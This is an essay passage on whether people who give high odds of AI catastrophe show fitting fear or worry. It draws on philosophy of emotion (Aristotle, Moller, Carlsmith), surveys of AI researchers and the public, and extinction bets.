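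A person who thinks a catastrophe is bound to happen, rather than just possible, may need a different feeling altogether. The classic source for this idea is Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion. He defined fear as the distress we feel when we picture a coming evil that could destroy us or cause us pain. The evil has to be great and seem near. He remarked that we all know we will die, but it doesn't trouble us because death is not close.

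He also thought that fear requires "some faint expectation of escape." His example is men who have been flogged nearly to death and have grown indifferent to the future. His evidence is that fear makes people think about what can be done, which nobody does when things are hopeless.

On this view, someone who thinks catastrophe has a 15% chance of happening should be afraid and looking for a way to avoid it. For someone who is certain of it, grief or resignation makes more sense. Marušić allows that people can have reason to grieve for a loss before it happens, and more reason as it comes closer. So an observer who looks only for fear will misjudge a person who believes catastrophe is certain. That person isn't missing a mood if they are calm and sad, but if they are calm and cheerful, it is again unclear what they really believe.

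Aristotle may have been wrong that fear requires hope. A prisoner who is certain to hang in the morning may be terrified all night. The prisoner faces something dreadful, and the terror fits it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the prisoner fears only what remains uncertain, such as how much it will hurt, or still partly expects a reprieve. Because Aristotle's argument rests on the fact that fear makes people deliberate, it shows that fear is useless to people without hope but leaves open whether their fear is inaccurate.

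In the same chapter, Aristotle also wrote that things are worse when we cannot help them, or cannot easily help them, and that terrible things are more terrible when they leave no chance of correcting a blunder. This can be consistent with his claim that fear requires some hope, if helplessness makes fear worse while any hope remains and only the loss of all hope ends it. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely and almost impossible to prevent would then have reason to be more frightened than people who think it less likely or easier to prevent.

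People often confuse two beliefs, that an outcome is certain and that they can't influence it. Musk told The Economist's editor that nobody could stop the momentum of AI, but he didn't say that catastrophe was certain. His last published odds give an 80% to 90% chance of avoiding one, which is far more than a faint hope, so his good cheer can't be the calm of a man who has given up. He could say that worrying is pointless because the result is out of his hands. That would be an argument about whether worry is useful, and an odd one for the owner of a large AI company to make.

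Aristotle wrote that people face danger calmly either because they have no experience of it or because they have the means to deal with it. In a storm at sea, one passenger is confident because he has never seen bad weather, and another because he has seen plenty and knows what to do, though both look equally calm. An AI researcher may be calm because they think alignment research is going well, as Belrose did, and then their calm fits their view. But no one has experienced human extinction, so some people's calm will come from inexperience.

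He also advised public speakers who want to frighten an audience to point out that the same thing has happened to stronger people and is happening to people like the listeners. No one who warns about extinction can do this. In Aristotle's account, people feel fear when they expect a particular harm from particular people at a particular time, and forecasts of an AI catastrophe tend to be vague about all three. A person could find such a forecast convincing and still not picture the event clearly enough to fear it.

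### Whether a fitting feeling may fade

Many people who give high odds of an AI catastrophe have done so for years, and whatever they felt at first may have worn off. Most of the philosophical debate about whether this kind of fading is a fault has been about grief.

Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, started from research on people whose husband or wife had died. One study found that the bereaved had significantly more symptoms of depression than a comparison group two months after the death, but not later. In another, nearly half of the participants did not show even mild depression. Moller noted that the studies relied mostly on self-reports, and that people probably exaggerate their grief because others expect them to grieve. He acknowledged that some people never recover, and that the risk of dying rises sharply for the surviving spouse.

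Judging sincerity by mood here would imply that many widows and widowers had never loved the person who died. Moller considered this conclusion and rejected it, because the same people had made sacrifices for their spouses and had suffered over their spouses' smallest misfortunes. He made a similar point about young academics, who dread being denied tenure but recover within a few months if it happens, often by blaming departmental politics. They weren't pretending to care beforehand. People have an elaborate capacity to adapt, and a muted reaction is better evidence of that capacity than of indifference. A researcher who no longer feels afraid of AI can give the same defense if something else shows their concern, as the sacrifices did in the marriages.

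Moller still thought there was something to regret. He argued that emotions are part of how we perceive what is valuable, so a person who has stopped feeling a loss has partly stopped seeing it. He imagined a species of aliens, the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but who shrug and check what is on television when a spouse drops dead in front of them. Most people find this troubling, even though the aliens are spared a great deal of pain. Aaron Smuts replied in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience* that such blindness is a concern, but he thought the main reason for dismay is that we will no longer care about the person who died.

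Marušić wrote that within a few weeks of his mother's sudden death at 55, he could lead his life more or less as before. This surprised him, because her death was his reason to grieve, and she was still dead. The natural explanation is that people have to carry on with their lives, and that he would have gone to pieces if his first grief had lasted. That shows that grieving less was good for him, but not that he had lost any less, just as the fact that a belief would make you miserable doesn't show that it is false.

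The passage of time doesn't explain why it becomes all right to grieve less, either. Marušić imagines a car accident that kills your mother and leaves you in a coma for ten years. When you wake up and hear the news, learning that she died a decade ago is no relief. He concludes that it does become all right to grieve less as we grieve, but that we can't fully make sense of this. While we think about the loss, we see no reason to stop grieving, and if we think instead about ourselves, we see a healing process and lose sight of what the grief was about.

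In his 2025 paper, Moller takes a harder line. He argues that a faded emotion often no longer fits, and that the only defense of its fading is that emotions have to reset in order to work. If you stayed furious with your parents forever over something they did when you were ten, your anger could never alert you to anything new. In one of his examples, fear fades while the danger continues. Soldiers new to the trenches jump at every bang, but later they just light a cigarette.

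Na'aman disagrees. He thinks emotions have a fitting length as well as a fitting shape and size. A moderately funny joke deserves a laugh, but not a week of laughter. Some emotions are "rationally self-consuming," meaning they become less fitting the longer they last, even when the facts behind them stay the same. He mentions in passing that intense fear may be right as a first reaction to danger and may then fittingly give way to an intention to neutralize the threat. If so, a researcher who was terrified ten years ago, changed careers because of it and now works on AI safety in good spirits isn't missing a feeling that the risk calls for.

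Moller's best objection to views like Na'aman's is the case of a new parent whose joy has subsided. A few months later, a journal rejects the parent's article and everything seems hopeless. Then the parent looks at the baby, thinks about what it means to have a child, and is intensely happy again. If the earlier joy had used up the reason for joy, this second happiness would be a mistake, and it plainly isn't. Moller also asks why it should be fitting for grief to fade after about three months rather than two hours or ten years. He suspects that those who call this fading fitting are just describing what people do.

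Schönherr thinks this debate has mixed up the question of whether grief fits a loss forever, because the past can't change, with the question of whether grief fades faster than love. The evidence on resilience bears only on the second question. He also considers the view that an emotion fits only while the person still cares. On that view, my fear that you will knock over my vase stops fitting when I stop caring about the vase. An observer who notices that someone's fear of extinction has faded can't tell from the person's face whether they have also stopped caring.

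Grief is an imperfect guide here because a danger, unlike a death, can grow, come closer or go away. Even if fear of AI may fade between pieces of news, it ought to be able to come back, as the parent's joy did. A researcher who looks untroubled in an interview may have adapted. But if an AI system did exactly what that researcher had long feared, and the researcher still showed no alarm and changed nothing, doubts about their sincerity would be much harder to answer.

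### The case for calm

Some people argue that calm is the right response from the start. Peter Saint-Andre notes in *Philosophy and Grief* that most ancient philosophers, including Socrates, the Stoics and the Buddha, discouraged grief, though Aristotle and Confucius were exceptions.

The Stoics argued that fear of death doesn't fit its object, like fear of the mouse in the alley. They held that fear involves the judgment that something bad is coming, and that nothing is truly bad except a fault of character. In their view, it is reasonable to avoid death where you honorably can, but death can't harm you as cowardice can. A Stoic could therefore say that extinction has a 15% chance, work hard to prevent it and sleep soundly. This argument is hard to accept, because it also applies to other people's deaths, including those of children. Few people who call AI a grave danger would agree that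 extinction isn't really bad, and the rest can't use the Stoics' reason for being calm. They can still take the more modest Stoic advice to concentrate on what they can control.

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, recommends calm without denying that the danger is terrible. He describes people who seem to carry an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to match it to the state of the world, like a film detective who grows grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger increases. He argues that the meter has perhaps a dozen settings at most, while the world has billions of people, so an accurate reading would stay at maximum for as long as civilization was in danger. He advises people to match their grimness to the work in front of them instead, becoming grim when a task is hard and relaxing when they can. He thinks a person can look at the bad things in the world, feel cold resolve, and then enjoy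 a picnic.

His premise about the seven settings is close to Moller's about the camera, but his conclusion is about usefulness. *Consider chilling out in 2028* questioned whether a feeling of doom is an objective perception of the danger, whereas Soares's advice would hold even if the feeling were perfectly accurate. The advice also weakens the missing mood test, because someone who has deliberately stopped matching their mood to the world will look the same at a 5% risk as at a 50% risk. Soares still advises resolve, though, so an observer can look for that in how the person works. Whether grimness helps people act is partly an empirical question, and the evidence comes later.

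*Call to Vigilance* (2021) closes Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks people's feelings should reflect the size of the situation. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, at more than 10% by 2036 and about two in three by 2100. He felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance" rather than excitement or fear. He wrote that people say "Woohoo" when they hear that something could be a billion-dollar company, but that the right response to the most important century is to feel somewhat sick and want to sit down and think.

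The mood he describes isn't plain fear, partly because his forecast covers good outcomes as well as disasters, and partly because he was unsure which actions would help and which would do harm. He therefore asked readers to be vigilant and warned them against rushing to "do something" and then moving on. Someone afraid of a bear has an obvious next step, or at least an obvious thing to avoid, but some hesitation is appropriate when people don't know what would help.

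Soares and Karnofsky disagree less than they appear to, because Karnofsky describes how someone feels when first taking in the idea, while Soares describes how to live with it for decades afterwards. A person could follow both, feeling sick in the first month and still going on picnics in the fifth year. Vigilance, as Karnofsky describes it, is hard for others to see, since a person thinking hard about what to do looks much like a person doing nothing. But he listed what it involves: learning about AI and the policies that affect it, moving one's career toward relevant work when the chance arises, getting to know others with the same concern, and taking any action that seems clearly good. Someone who says they have been vigilant for five years should be able to point to some of these.

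## How large the gap is between stated danger and worry

Muehlhauser based his complaint about machine learning researchers on impressions from conversations. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 15% or even 40%, but he did not count how many seemed untroubled. He also noted that they might have reached their numbers "after some discussion and argument." Someone who says 15% at the end of a long argument may just be conceding a point. Even if they mean it, they may have believed it for only ten minutes, which is too short to change their mood or career.

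Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee on November 26, 2025, that there was "a general missing mood" about where AI is heading. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that the race to build superhuman AI will probably end in human extinction. According to the official transcript, the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he was agreeing with an MP who thought people were fascinated by the uses of AI but could not conceive where it might lead. Even setting aside the risk of losing control of AI, Bourgon said, the companies are talking about building systems that would make all cognitive labor economically redundant, and they expect to come close within a few years.

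Bourgon was talking about people in general. Most of them, like the readers Oliver saw around London, have never said how likely they think the danger is. He had told the committee earlier that most people don't understand the threat, which would be enough to explain their calm.

### Four things to measure

Surveys can test these impressions, but they measure different things:

- *Stated probability* is how likely a person says a catastrophe is.
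- *Worry* is what the person feels about it, and how often.
- *Salience* is how readily it comes to mind when nobody has brought it up.
- *Action* is what the person does about it, such as changing jobs, giving money or voting differently.

We can measure the gap only if the same people answer at least two of these questions. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 adults give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 40 out of 100 worry about AI a lot. If all 40 worriers are among the 60, then 20 of the 60 see a serious danger but don't worry much about it. If none of the worriers are, then none of the 60 worry much.

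Pollsters who ask the same people both questions can count how many gave both answers. If they publish only the totals, we can still work out the minimum, as in the example. If the totals come from two different polls, we also have to assume that the two groups were alike.

### AI researchers

The largest set of probabilities from AI researchers dates from the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those invited. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

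| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, because the second includes the first. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates.

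The typical respondent was also much less pessimistic than the people Muehlhauser described. Spread evenly, the respondent's 5% chance over 100 years is 0.05% a year, while the other group's 15% chance over 30 years is 0.5% a year, ten times as much. Calm would be most surprising in the researchers with the highest estimates. About one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people.

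On the same assumption, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. It isn't obvious what mood to expect from someone who thinks AI will probably make the world much better but might kill everyone.

Grace and colleagues asked the researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios *deserved* over the next thirty years, and 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. They did not ask how worried the researchers felt, and a person can think a danger deserves concern without feeling worried about it.

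Some of the survey questions came closer to action. Of the respondents, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on. This looks like a gap between how important people say a problem is and how much effort they think it merits, although someone could believe that a very hard problem is not yet worth much more effort.

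When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower and 38% chose faster. Because 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, at least 23% must have done so without preferring slower progress. Some of them may have thought, as Belrose did, that slower progress would make things worse.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objected that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. It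 adds that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%.

That is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the sample, but it weakens the case for a gap. One of the options for people who had thought very little was "I can't remember thinking about this." If these people still wrote down 5%, they probably made up the number while filling in the questionnaire, and we shouldn't expect an opinion formed that way to affect their mood.

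Estimates of small probabilities are also unstable. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. They gave the much lower numbers after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that the survey has this problem, because someone who really meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and because researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. The first reason is weaker, because a person can sincerely write 5% and still abandon it when asked whether extinction is really 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning.

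AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear what respondents pictured. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some people wrote in about other harms. Someone picturing humans losing political control to machines might not feel what we would expect from someone picturing their children dying.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about attitudes instead of probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Their answers are consistent if they think the danger is real but exaggerated. The overlap may also reflect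 acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

Field's 77% is the share of people who think that researchers in general should be concerned. It doesn't measure their own worry, because they may not include themselves. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Academics and people in industry leaned toward calling the risks overstated, but they mostly agreed that researchers should be concerned about them.

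O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, measured which worries about AI were most salient to researchers. In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

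Only 3.4% named existential risk, slightly fewer than named hype (5.1%). The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). People who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment, but the figures were still only 5% and 1%. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

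At most 12% of the answers were about existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent systems, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment. As a rough comparison, 38% of respondents in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the two groups had similar views, at least 26% of AI researchers, or about two-thirds of that 38%, would give something like extinction at least a 10% chance but name something else as their main worry.

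This is probably the best evidence of a gap among researchers, but the gap is between probability and salience. The question allowed only one answer, and someone can worry most about misinformation, which they already see every week, and also worry a good deal about a 10% chance of extinction. The question also didn't measure how strong the worry was, so a researcher who lies awake over jobs counts the same as one who is barely concerned about them.

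*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study, compares severity with concern. The 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralization of power (23.5%), which also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth for concern but only 20th for severity. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their concerns from the full list, so the difference could mean that people worry about the wrong things, or just that specialists and outsiders see the same risk differently.

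### The American public

Pollsters ask the public about worry more often than about probability. But in 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans both how likely AI was to cause human extinction and how much they worried in daily life about AI. Most said they worried little or not at all. The mention of daily life makes this a question about what people experience. Many more people say yes when asked whether a danger is concerning, but that question mainly calls for a judgment.

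Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) reports that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). By comparison, Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

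Many more people are concerned about the survival of the human race than about their own jobs, even though extinction would end every job. This may be partly because the Quinnipiac question was about what future systems could do, with no date given, and a 60-year-old worker may expect to retire before such systems arrive. The difference suggests that many of the 73% were judging what is possible, and that far fewer feel threatened themselves.

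Warnings about extinction filled the news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and other current and former employees spoke out. The polls allow one direct comparison with the months before. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of adults told Quinnipiac in mid-March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September it was 53%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so this is no real change. But a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life, so the comparison is weak evidence about that fear.

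Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, who have seen the same advances in AI, it went from 45% to 44%.

Politics also affects how grave people say other problems are. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 80% of Republicans called inflation a very big problem in May 2024, under a Democratic president, and 55% did in April 2026, under a Republican one. The share of Democrats who said so rose from 46% to 74%. Some of the increase among liberals may therefore reflect distrust of the government handling AI rather than a higher estimate of the danger.

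A poll taken for Politico between September 13 and 15 comes closer to asking for a probability. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that of 2,064 adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarizes this as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk," which groups people who expect the end of the world with people who only think it possible.

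If the 17% meant what they said, about one American adult in six expects AI to destroy humanity. A missing mood would be easiest to see in this group, and a pollster could have asked them whether they sleep badly or still save for retirement. Without such questions, we can't distinguish people who actually expect this from people who chose the most dramatic answer on an online form.

In the poll, 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and the rest didn't know. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not say they wanted a pause. Quinnipiac, which offered more options, found that 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is slightly more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival.

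There may be little gap between what the public says about the danger and what it says the country should do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults taken September 16 to 18, reports that most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but very few want to stop AI completely. Most think the United States has to develop AI faster than China, and many expect medical and scientific breakthroughs. Someone who is worried could still prefer a slowdown to a ban for those reasons.

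However, supporting a policy in a poll takes little effort. It shows what people would like companies and the government to do, but not whether they would write to a member of Congress or change their vote to get it.

When Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it by themselves, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Much of the 73% may therefore reflect fear of what other people will do with AI.

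### A change of estimate at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Because the same people answered every question, there is no need to match one poll to another.

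The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40% to 60% range before the event to the 60% to 80% range afterward, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

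People who chose to attend a talk with that title are not typical, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They had also just listened to Soares for an hour and may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Field, by contrast, had his experts read one of four short passages, including a vivid account of the near future, and found only slight changes in their views. Still, the Harvard figures show that some people will change their estimate of such a probability by 20 percentage points in an evening. A week later, their moods might have come to match their new estimates, or their estimates might have fallen back.

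Beforehand, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Afterward, 96% agreed, and strong agreement had risen from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

This statement is a poor test of how grave people think the danger is. Before the event, 43% of the audience gave a probability below 40%, so at least 36% of the audience must have done so and still agreed. That is reasonable, since even a 5% chance of extinction would justify making its prevention a priority. But agreement therefore can't distinguish someone who expects to die from someone who thinks the risk is worth some research. The wording also makes it easy to agree, because people only have to accept that preventing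 extinction matters and have nothing to weigh against it.

### Grave dangers that few people volunteer

Nuclear war raised the same puzzle during the Cold War. Many Americans considered it a grave danger, but they rarely named it when interviewers asked for the country's most important problem. The sociologist Howard Schuman, with Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick, wrote about why in 1986. People feared nuclear war when someone mentioned it, but were otherwise thinking about other things.

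When asked which issues matter most, Americans still tend to name politics and money. WTOP News' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics and government as the country's top issue in 2025. About a third of young Americans named the economy and affordability. At the end of October 2026, a month after the Quinnipiac poll on human survival, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

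Surveys that ask people to rate problems one at a time give a different impression from surveys that make them choose. In an April 2026 Pew Research Center survey, more than 60% of adults called each of five problems very big, including the federal budget deficit and the role of money in politics. Someone answering this kind of survey can also call AI a very big problem without rating any other problem lower.

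Climate change is the closest current parallel. For years, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have asked Americans how worried they are about it and how much it matters to their vote. Most say they are at least somewhat worried, but voters usually rank it well below the economy in importance. Few people would conclude from this that most people who worry about the climate are pretending. A voter who puts the economy first may still think that a ruined climate, or human extinction, would be far worse than a recession, because the question is about what should decide their vote this year.

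## When the danger is stated but not fully believed

People can report a probability honestly even though it doesn't affect their feelings or decisions. Muehlhauser suspected this of the researchers he described. This can happen in several ways, each of which would lead to different behavior.

### Borrowed numbers

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a first-person account of stating a danger without fully believing it. When its author thinks through the subject themselves, they conclude that AI will probably not destroy the world. But they might be wrong, and they don't want to be the idiot who called the danger silly, so for the purposes of discussion they accept a 25% chance of doom, which they note is equivalent to billions of deaths in expectation. They can't make themselves feel a doom they don't really expect, and they believe this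 is where missing moods come from.

If this is right, many people have one estimate of the danger that they would give if they had never heard anyone else's, and another that they give now. A survey could ask for both. The difference would be large for people who defer to others, and their mood would match the first estimate.

However, people often have strong feelings about things they know only on someone else's authority. A patient who can't read a scan is still frightened when the radiologist explains it. The patient has no competing opinion, whereas the essay's author keeps their own and adopts 25% as a courtesy, which is closer to a concession than to an estimate. Real deference would change the person's own number. Someone whose own estimate was 1%, and who gave equal weight to the experts' 25%, would end up at 13%. If they were calm at 13%, we would still need to explain why.

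The author also attributes their calm to an unusually detached temperament, and says they probably wouldn't panic even if an unstoppable asteroid were heading for Earth. If they are that detached, we could infer very little about their inside view from their mood either.

### Beliefs that stay in words

The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs guide what people do without effort. People accept reflective beliefs because of another belief, such as that a priest or teacher is always right, and may only half understand them. Sperber's best-known example comes from the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, who held that leopards are Christian and keep the fasts of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. The Dorze still guarded their livestock as carefully on fast days as on other days.

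A forecast of extinction could be a belief of this kind. A person might defend it in arguments and repeat it to journalists while making every practical decision as if they had never heard of it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "belief in belief" for the conviction that it is good to believe something. A researcher might feel that serious people ought to have a p(doom) of at least 10%, and so report one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated the idea in 2007 with Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor offers to listen for its breathing, the man says it is inaudible. When the visitor offers to throw flour to reveal its outline, he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argued that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of him expects to find no dragon. We should therefore expect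 people who report a p(doom) for this reason to have excuses ready when someone proposes a costly test. But people who really do expect extinction also have excuses, some of them good, so an excuse alone doesn't show that someone lacks the belief.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" in 2008 for an automatic response to how things appear, which can conflict with what a person believes. Tourists on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them but tremble anyway. AI may produce the reverse case, in which a researcher believes AI could cause a disaster but feels little alarm because the office looks the same as it did yesterday. On Gendler's account, this researcher does believe the forecast, just as the tourists believe the glass is safe. The researcher's considered decisions should follow that belief, even if immediate reactions don't. For example, the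 researcher might look untroubled on a podcast but have changed jobs because of the danger.

Some people may not have worked through what their belief implies. A researcher could weigh the arguments, settle on a 15% chance of catastrophe, and never think about that number when deciding whether to have children. Being asked about this would startle such a person and might be enough to change their plans, whereas someone who states the danger without fully believing it would answer fluently and change nothing.

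### Carlsmith's head and gut

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a conflict between his head and his gut. When he first heard about the risk from AI, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously but couldn't picture the danger. He pictured charred cities when he thought of nuclear war and body bags when he thought of pandemics, but he had no such image for AI. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked, he asked someone in the kitchen how to imagine AI killing everyone, and they answered "whirling knives." He met some people who were terrified or depressed, and many others whose heads were convinced but whose guts still expected normal life.

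At the time, Carlsmith thought his gut doubts might be a reason to be more skeptical. Treating a missing mood as a test of sincerity tends to overlook this possibility, that a person may mean their number but the number may be too high. Carlsmith still thinks that people who don't feel or act like they believe something should stop and wonder about it. But he has come to trust his gut less about AI. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet using the new ones still shook him. He concluded that his gut feelings hadn't reflected information he already had.

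He argues that people who expect to become more worried later should, on average, be more worried now. This follows from a rule of probability: your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you expect to have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart." If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their estimate today should be:

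0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If this person says 10% today, they are being inconsistent, because the first term alone comes to 40%. Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because the scary smart model is still far away. In the abstract, they might guess that their estimate would be only 20% after seeing such a model, which gives 18% overall, but when they do see it, their estimate jumps to 50%.

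He shows how this could cost them money. Suppose that, before the release, they agree to sell a ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, so they expect it to be worth $20 to them. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30. (He ignores the question of how anyone would collect.)

The same rule limits how much more worried you can expect to become. Suppose you put the risk at 5% but think there is a 60% chance that you will someday put it at 10% or more. Your average future estimate is then at least 0.6 × 10% = 6%, which contradicts your current 5%. In general, you can give at most a 1/x chance to your estimate growing to x times its current size, so you can give doubling at most a 50% chance.

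Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists (5 ÷ 65). He was in effect predicting that, if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure that they would not cause a catastrophe. He realized he would be much more scared than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

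Some increases in worry are predictable and reasonable. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, suggested the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and you think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will soon see a sign saying so. There is an 80% chance that your estimate will soon rise to 10% and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%. In the same way, someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe can expect to become a little more worried, but they can't expect their estimate of the risk to rise from 8% to 50%.

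The argument also assumes that your later reaction will be better informed. People with a phobia of flying know a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen much more of it.

The rule is about probabilities and doesn't settle how people should feel. One of Carlsmith's comparisons is with young men who go to war. A recruit might correctly predict that some of his friends will die and still be horrified when they do. Someone who expects to become more frightened of AI in the same way doesn't need to raise their p(doom). Carlsmith also warns that making the danger more vivid isn't always good for people.

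### Betting on the end of the world

If people's words and faces are unreliable signs of what they believe, we could look at what they do with their money. Betting on extinction is difficult because nobody can collect if it happens. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The person who expects the world to end receives money now and pays back a larger amount if the world survives.

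Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet like this in 2017, which Caplan describes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth."

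Yudkowsky made the bet because Caplan had never lost a public one, and Yudkowsky wanted to use that record to help keep the world from ending. He asked Caplan to state this motive in the announcement.

Caplan noted that $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 5.5%, so he saw this mainly as a bet that real rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at a real rate of 2%, a debt of $200 due in 13 years would be worth about $155 today. Taking $100 for it would make financial sense only if he thought there was at least a 35% chance that he would never have to repay it. A researcher who puts the risk at 15% should therefore refuse the bet, and refusing it isn't evidence that they doubt their own estimate.

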